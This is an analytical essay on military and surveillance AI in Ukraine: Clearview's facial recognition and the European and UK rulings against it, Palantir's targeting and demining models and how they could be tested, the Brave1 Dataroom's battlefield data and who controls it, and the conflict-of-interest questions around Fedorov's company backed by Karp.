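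The children's cases show that the benefits are real, but not that Ukraine needs the same access for customs, banking or drug investigations. Fedorov named customs and banking as possible areas for Clearview's technology in April 2023, and Ton-That told Ukrinform that month that the company was considering Ukraine as a test site for new products. Clearview was already gaining from the arrangement. Ton-That said in the cover story that Ukrainian engineers had "definitely made our product a lot better".

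### European fines and the British case

French, Greek, Italian and Dutch regulators have fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb. The Dutch regulator imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million, in September 2024. It also banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands, Fortune (2024) reported. Clearview did not challenge the EU decisions in court. It has no office in the EU and has not paid the fines, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria, because prosecutors there can pursue individuals who travel to Europe.

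Clearview has contested only the British decision. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, but the Upper Tribunal largely reversed this in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that serving foreign police and governments did not put the company outside UK data protection law.

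The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19–21 October 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed by early December. One of the three grounds concerns customers like Ukraine. Clearview argues that UK law does not cover processing it does as part of its services to foreign states, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. If Clearview loses, a lower tribunal must still decide whether the fine and the notice were justified. The company argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. If so, Ukraine could lose the tool because of a British ruling, although the unpaid EU fines have not had that effect.

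### Ukraine in 2026

Ukrainian investigators still use Clearview, according to AI Justice Atlas' *Ukraine* (2026), a University of Oxford survey with information up to June 2026. It gives no newer figures for users, searches or errors. Ukraine has no law specifically on AI in criminal justice, so general data-protection law applies. Critics called that law outdated in 2023, and a replacement closer to the GDPR passed its first reading in parliament in November 2024.

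Police also have Safe City, a national network of street cameras. In larger cities the cameras can recognise faces, and in some of these they can send an alert when a particular person appears. Human Rights Watch has criticised the lack of safeguards and pointed to police officers' unauthorised access to personal data. The Atlas does not report any connection between Safe City and Clearview. If police did connect them, they could identify people in the street as they walked past, and Ton-That's argument that searches only follow events would no longer hold. Clearview has also built a prototype that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates, according to *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026).

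Joining the EU would make Ukraine's use of the tool harder to defend. Ukraine has been a candidate since June 2022. Members must apply EU privacy law, and several regulators have found that Clearview's database violates it. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption might cover identifying Russian soldiers, but it would be much harder to apply to use in a drug case or by a bank.

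## Testing in war and who answers for it

The phrase "war lab" covers three activities. Soldiers use a tool because it helps them fight. Engineers test it, which means deciding beforehand what would count as success, measuring the result and having a way to stop if it goes badly. Companies show it to potential buyers.

Soldiers can use a tool for years without anyone testing it. If a brigade adopts a program and keeps it, the company learns that soldiers find it worth having, but not how often it is wrong. A buyer who sees "Tested in Ukraine" on a product learns even less, because the label doesn't include the results.

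Jorritt Kaminga of RAIN, a research firm specialising in defence AI, told Bergengruen that Ukraine was "a living laboratory" where some systems could mature through live experiments and quick revision. According to UNITED24 Media, soldiers try equipment at the front, units report what happened, engineers adjust it, and the next version goes back into use. Karp argued that this process exposes ideas that only sound good in theory (Litnarovych, 2026, *Ukraine Is Showing the World*).

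He is probably right about equipment whose failures soldiers can see. A pilot knows at once when jamming has brought down a drone. But if software labels a farmer's lorry as a military one, video of the burning lorry after the strike won't reveal the error.

### Ranking minefields and proposing targets

The economy ministry's demining model ranks land by how much good clearing it would do. According to InnovationAus' *Ukraine touts ‘priceless’ battlefield data as key to West’s support*, Fedorov said Palantir's technology helped determine which areas to demine first and where to build underground schools.

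A test would not be hard to design. The ministry could, for example, use the model in 20 of 40 similar districts and let officials choose as before in the other 20. After a season, it could compare how much farmland each clearance team had returned to use and how many people mines had injured. If the districts using the model did worse, the ministry could go back to the old method. A bad ranking can still hurt someone by delaying clearance of a dangerous field, but deminers check the ground before farmers return, whatever the model recommended.

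A model that proposes targets is much harder to test. Its mistakes can kill people, and records of strikes are poor evidence of whether it was right. Engineers can't learn from them which targets the model missed, and can learn little about the proposals that officers rejected. Video of an explosion confirms that a weapon hit something, but not that the people there were soldiers. If engineers retrain the model on these records, they may be training it on mistakes labeled as successes.

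It would be safer to run the model first without showing officers its proposals. Analysts would later compare the proposals with what drone crews and other sources had established about the same places. The army would decide in advance what error rate would make it withdraw the model. Ukraine may have done this in secret, but neither its government nor Palantir appears to have published such a test.

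### Power in private hands

Bergengruen's concern about private power rests on four claims:

- The key technologies of war now come from companies.
- Companies do not answer to voters.
- War permits what the law bars at home.
- Tools proven in war spread to other countries.

If all four are true, companies can develop invasive tools in a country too desperate to refuse them, then sell them in places where nobody agreed to the experiment.

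Steve Blank, a co-founder of Stanford's Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation, supported the first claim, telling Bergengruen that this was the first war in which most critical technologies were commercial products and did not come from federally funded laboratories. That was largely true of communications and intelligence in 2022. Bienvenue and colleagues count at least 18 American technology companies directly supporting Ukraine by February 2024, including the satellite imagery firms Maxar, Planet and BlackSky. "Most" is harder to defend, because both sides were then fighting largely with artillery. Ukraine has also since built some of its own replacements, above all Delta.

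Private companies have made weapons for centuries, but Bienvenue and colleagues point to a newer kind of dependence. An army can fire a shell it has bought without asking the manufacturer, whereas a company such as Palantir keeps proprietary control of software the army uses every day, and the army may need the company for updates and repairs.

Rita Konaev asked what would happen when companies in Ukraine no longer shared American national-security goals: "What happens the day after?" Elon Musk had already provided an example. He wrote in September 2023 that he had refused an emergency request to switch on Starlink as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He feared escalation, perhaps reasonably, but he was a businessman making a decision that usually belongs to governments.

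There is no public sign that Palantir has refused Ukraine anything in this way. Bienvenue and colleagues are more worried about its incentives. When a company's market value depends on how well it seems to perform in a war, its interests may differ from those of the state it supplies. They cite a Bain & Company finding that the value of venture-capital deals in defence grew eighteenfold between 2014 and 2023.

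They also argue that authority is moving from states to companies, but their evidence for this is thinner. They observe that "precision targeting" has not prevented devastating civilian casualties in Ukraine, but Russian attacks have caused most of those casualties, and Palantir does not supply Russia.

Amnesty International's criticism of Palantir exposes a gap in the argument about voters. American voters elected the governments that used Palantir's tools to find migrants, but the migrants could not vote. Amnesty held that the company had its own responsibility to protect human rights, whatever its customers ordered, and objected to leaving governments to judge how the technology was used. Karp answered that he had a moral duty to give Western governments the best technology, which still leaves that judgement to them.

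### The elected government

Ukraine's government has a good reply to the charge that companies are running its war. Voters elected it, it chose the tools, and its officers command the strikes. In May 2026, four years after Karp's first visit, Zelensky still wanted to work with Palantir, and the two agreed that their teams would stay in touch, according to the President of Ukraine. A company supplying a government under these conditions is hardly the "independent actor" that Bergengruen feared.

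The reply is weaker for 2022, when Ukraine accepted almost anything it was offered because Russian troops were threatening its capital. It also depends on voters being able to remove a government whose choices they dislike. Ukraine does not hold elections under martial law, so the parliamentary election due in October 2023 did not take place.

Voters also need to know what their government has agreed to. In 2024, the German Marshall Fund's *Advanced Technologies in the War in Ukraine* identified Palantir's confidential agreements with the government as a concern. Some secrecy is unavoidable in a war, but a government can publish who owns its data without revealing where its weapons are.

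Officials have become more selective about which companies they let near the front, which shows that they had the power to refuse. Being selective helps protect Ukraine from useless products and from companies that only want its data, but it doesn't replace measuring how often the companies' software is wrong.

### Which rules apply

Karp was right that Palantir could do things in the war that it could not do at home, but he lumped several kinds of rules together. Ukraine loosened its purchasing rules so that new equipment could reach soldiers in weeks instead of years. Privacy protections also weakened, as Clearview's work there shows, but the rules on whom an army may attack did not change.

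Ukraine and Russia are both parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. It requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also call the attack off if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An officer who approves a target proposed by software without checking it is still responsible for the attack, and so is the state.

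The supplier is much harder to hold responsible. The International Criminal Court can try a company's executives but not the company itself. To convict an executive of aiding a war crime by supplying software, prosecutors would generally have to show that the executive meant to help someone commit it.

Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state acquires or adopts something, so it makes no difference that Palantir charged Ukraine nothing.

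It is less clear whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. On a narrow reading, the article covers only things that do damage, which excludes a program that only informs an officer. On a wider reading, software that determines which targets an officer considers is part of the army's method of attack. The wider reading makes more sense for a model that proposes targets, because a systematic error could lead to many unlawful strikes before anyone noticed. Even the wider reading would not cover the minefield model or a program that only displays a map.

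Even a thorough review could soon be out of date if Palantir's models do change with each strike. Officers in March may be using a different version from the one lawyers examined in January. States also have no duty to publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether Ukraine carried one out.

If Ukraine joined the EU, the EU's AI Act would cover a civilian ministry's minefield model, though probably with few obligations. The Act's military exemption would exclude a far more dangerous model that proposes targets. The exemption stops applying to a military system if a company sells it for civilian or police use in the EU.

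Governments at United Nations talks in Geneva have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and their expert group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a result. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. A treaty limited to weapons that select and strike targets on their own would not cover most of the software in Bergengruen's story, because an officer makes the decision. The UN General Assembly passed a broader, non-binding resolution on military AI in December 2024.

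### Where the tools have spread

Konaev called the prospects for proliferation "crazy", and Blank said that "the genie's out of the bottle". Bergengruen cited Taiwan and Israel as signs that wartime lessons and tools were already spreading.

Taiwan cited Ukraine as a blueprint when it brought commercial drone makers and aerospace firms into its military's drone programme. It copied how Ukraine organised the work, which does not require buying any tool used there. Israel, by contrast, made a deal with Palantir itself. The company's executives were surprised that the Israelis let them announce it, and a person familiar with the discussions said it was "almost as if the relationship itself would act as a military deterrence". A deal can deter adversaries without any evidence of how accurate the software is.

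Other customers have turned Palantir away. Constanze and Vorkul report in *Palantir is really toxic* that the Swiss army decided against it, France's domestic intelligence agency no longer wants it, and London's mayor blocked a police contract. A senior German military official said the armed forces did not intend to give Palantir contracts. Karp replied by pointing to Palantir's use on battlefields, Harici reported, but Germany already knew about that. Germany's digital minister wanted a European alternative in the long term.

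Political loyalties can also work against Palantir. Its head for the UK and Europe said its support for Ukraine had become controversial in the United States, while its support for Israel was causing a backlash in Europe (Mukhina, 2026, *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash*). War has given Palantir publicity and probably some customers. But the claim that proven tools spread is too strong, because nobody has published the proof and many buyers care more about whom they would depend on.

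### The Brave1 Dataroom

By 2026 Ukraine had years of recordings from the war, which developers could use to train AI models. Foreign companies and governments wanted these recordings more than a place to try their products.

Ukraine's defence ministry announced the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where vetted developers train AI models on battlefield data, on 21 January 2026. The platform runs on Palantir's software and began with visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Service members collected the material. It covers different sensors, weather conditions and times of day, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

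At launch, only Ukrainian companies could use it. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes these companies training their own AI, though its headline gives the impression that Palantir was training its own. By May, more than 100 Ukrainian companies were working on 80 models, according to the Odessa Journal.

Of the projects called war labs, the Dataroom comes closest to a place for testing. Developers can train a model on some recordings and test it on others left out of the training. Ukrainian officials have also set measurable air defence goals of identifying every aerial target and intercepting at least 95%. Shaheds suit this work relatively well because they carry no crew, although a false alarm could waste an interceptor or endanger another aircraft. A model that does well on recordings would still need to be tested in the air,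 because Russia may have changed the drone since it was filmed.

### Who controls the data

According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026), the government's announcements about the Dataroom do not specify who owns the datasets, whether Palantir can see, keep or use them elsewhere, or what the financial terms are. Palantir wrote in 2020 that it does not and cannot reuse its clients' data for its own purposes. That general policy predates the Dataroom by years, and the Dataroom contract could be stricter or looser.

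Valerii Markus, a soldier and popular blogger, asked what Ukraine was getting in return for its data. He called the data the country's "main international capital" and thought Ukraine might be trading it for free use of a program. He wrote that "we are paying with blood for data" that others could turn into money and influence. dev.ua's *I see a disturbing picture* also reports that he admitted he did not have all the information. This supports his complaint, because the government had not published the terms he was asking for.

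In September 2026, Iryna Terekh, co-founder of the Ukrainian defence company Fire Point, compared the transfer of data to Palantir with Ukraine's surrender of its nuclear weapons in the 1990s. In her view, Ukraine accepted Palantir's system because it had none of its own ready, and gave away what it could have turned into a valuable export. 24 Канал's *Злили просто так* (2026), which reported the interview, also says that all Ukrainian military information systems connect to Palantir's cloud and that all data from the front automatically reaches the Americans.

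The article offers no evidence for that sweeping claim, which also conflicts with Karp's "no access" statement to Bild, though his statement concerned air defence and targeting and may not cover the Dataroom. Like Karp, Terekh has a commercial interest, since her company could benefit if Ukraine favoured domestic developers. The Accounting Chamber, which has already audited Brave1, could check the contract and the access records and publish its conclusion without releasing any battlefield data.

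"Control" should also cover what a company learns from the data. A model trained on a million images keeps what it learned after someone deletes the images. Engineers who spend a year on Ukraine's problems take that experience to their next customer. A contract that only bans copying files would leave both benefits with the company.

The same issue arises with governments. On 24 August 2026 Ukraine agreed to give British companies and researchers access to Avengers AI Labs, its own collection of millions of battlefield images. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reported that Britain was the first foreign partner to get access. Two months later Denariez (2026), in *Ukraine: The Quiet Battle Over Who Owns The Experience of War*, pointed to a clause of a few lines in a British competition's rules that settles who will own what machines learn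 from the war. Ukrainians can at least dispute written rules like these, whereas for the Dataroom they have only general assurances.

### Fedorov's company

In September 2026, Fedorov announced a company with Karp's backing. Because he had overseen the Dataroom as defence minister, the announcement shifted the dispute from data to Fedorov himself.

Murdoch (2026), in *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing*, reported that the announcement named Karp as the investor in Fedorov's new firm. Some coverage blurred the difference between Karp and Palantir. Semafor's headline called the firm "Palantir-backed", and the summary of a Norwegian article, Poensgen (2026), *Palantir-sjefen hjelper Fedorov*, said Fedorov was working with Palantir itself. Karp's investment gives a stake in the business to the man who runs Palantir rather than to the company.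 That distinction matters for Palantir's accounts, but it does little to remove the possible conflict of interest.

Tetiana Nikolaienko, a journalist and deputy head of the defence ministry's public anti-corruption council, objected the day after the announcement. She said the ministry under Fedorov gave Palantir military data, and Karp then invested in the former minister's company. She contrasted this with a rule at Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency that bars former employees for a year from handling contracts with the agency. She also asked how Ukraine could stop people selling raw battlefield video after such an example. Oleksii Honcharenko, a member of parliament, had already pointed out that Fedorov must still protect state secrets after leaving office, according to ZN.ua's *Військові дані в обмін на інвестиції?*.

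The order of events does not prove that Fedorov traded data for an investment. Palantir had been working in Ukraine for about four years, and an investor who wanted to enter Ukrainian defence technology had obvious reasons to choose him. It would help to know when he and Karp first discussed the company. If he was still minister then, he was negotiating his future with the head of a firm whose access to Ukrainian data his ministry controlled.

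A waiting period for former ministers would reduce this risk without requiring anyone to prove a corrupt bargain. It would also have drawbacks, since Ukraine needs people who understand its war to build things quickly. But if Fedorov had been required to wait a year before dealing with former suppliers, he could still have started a company, as long as he found a different first investor.
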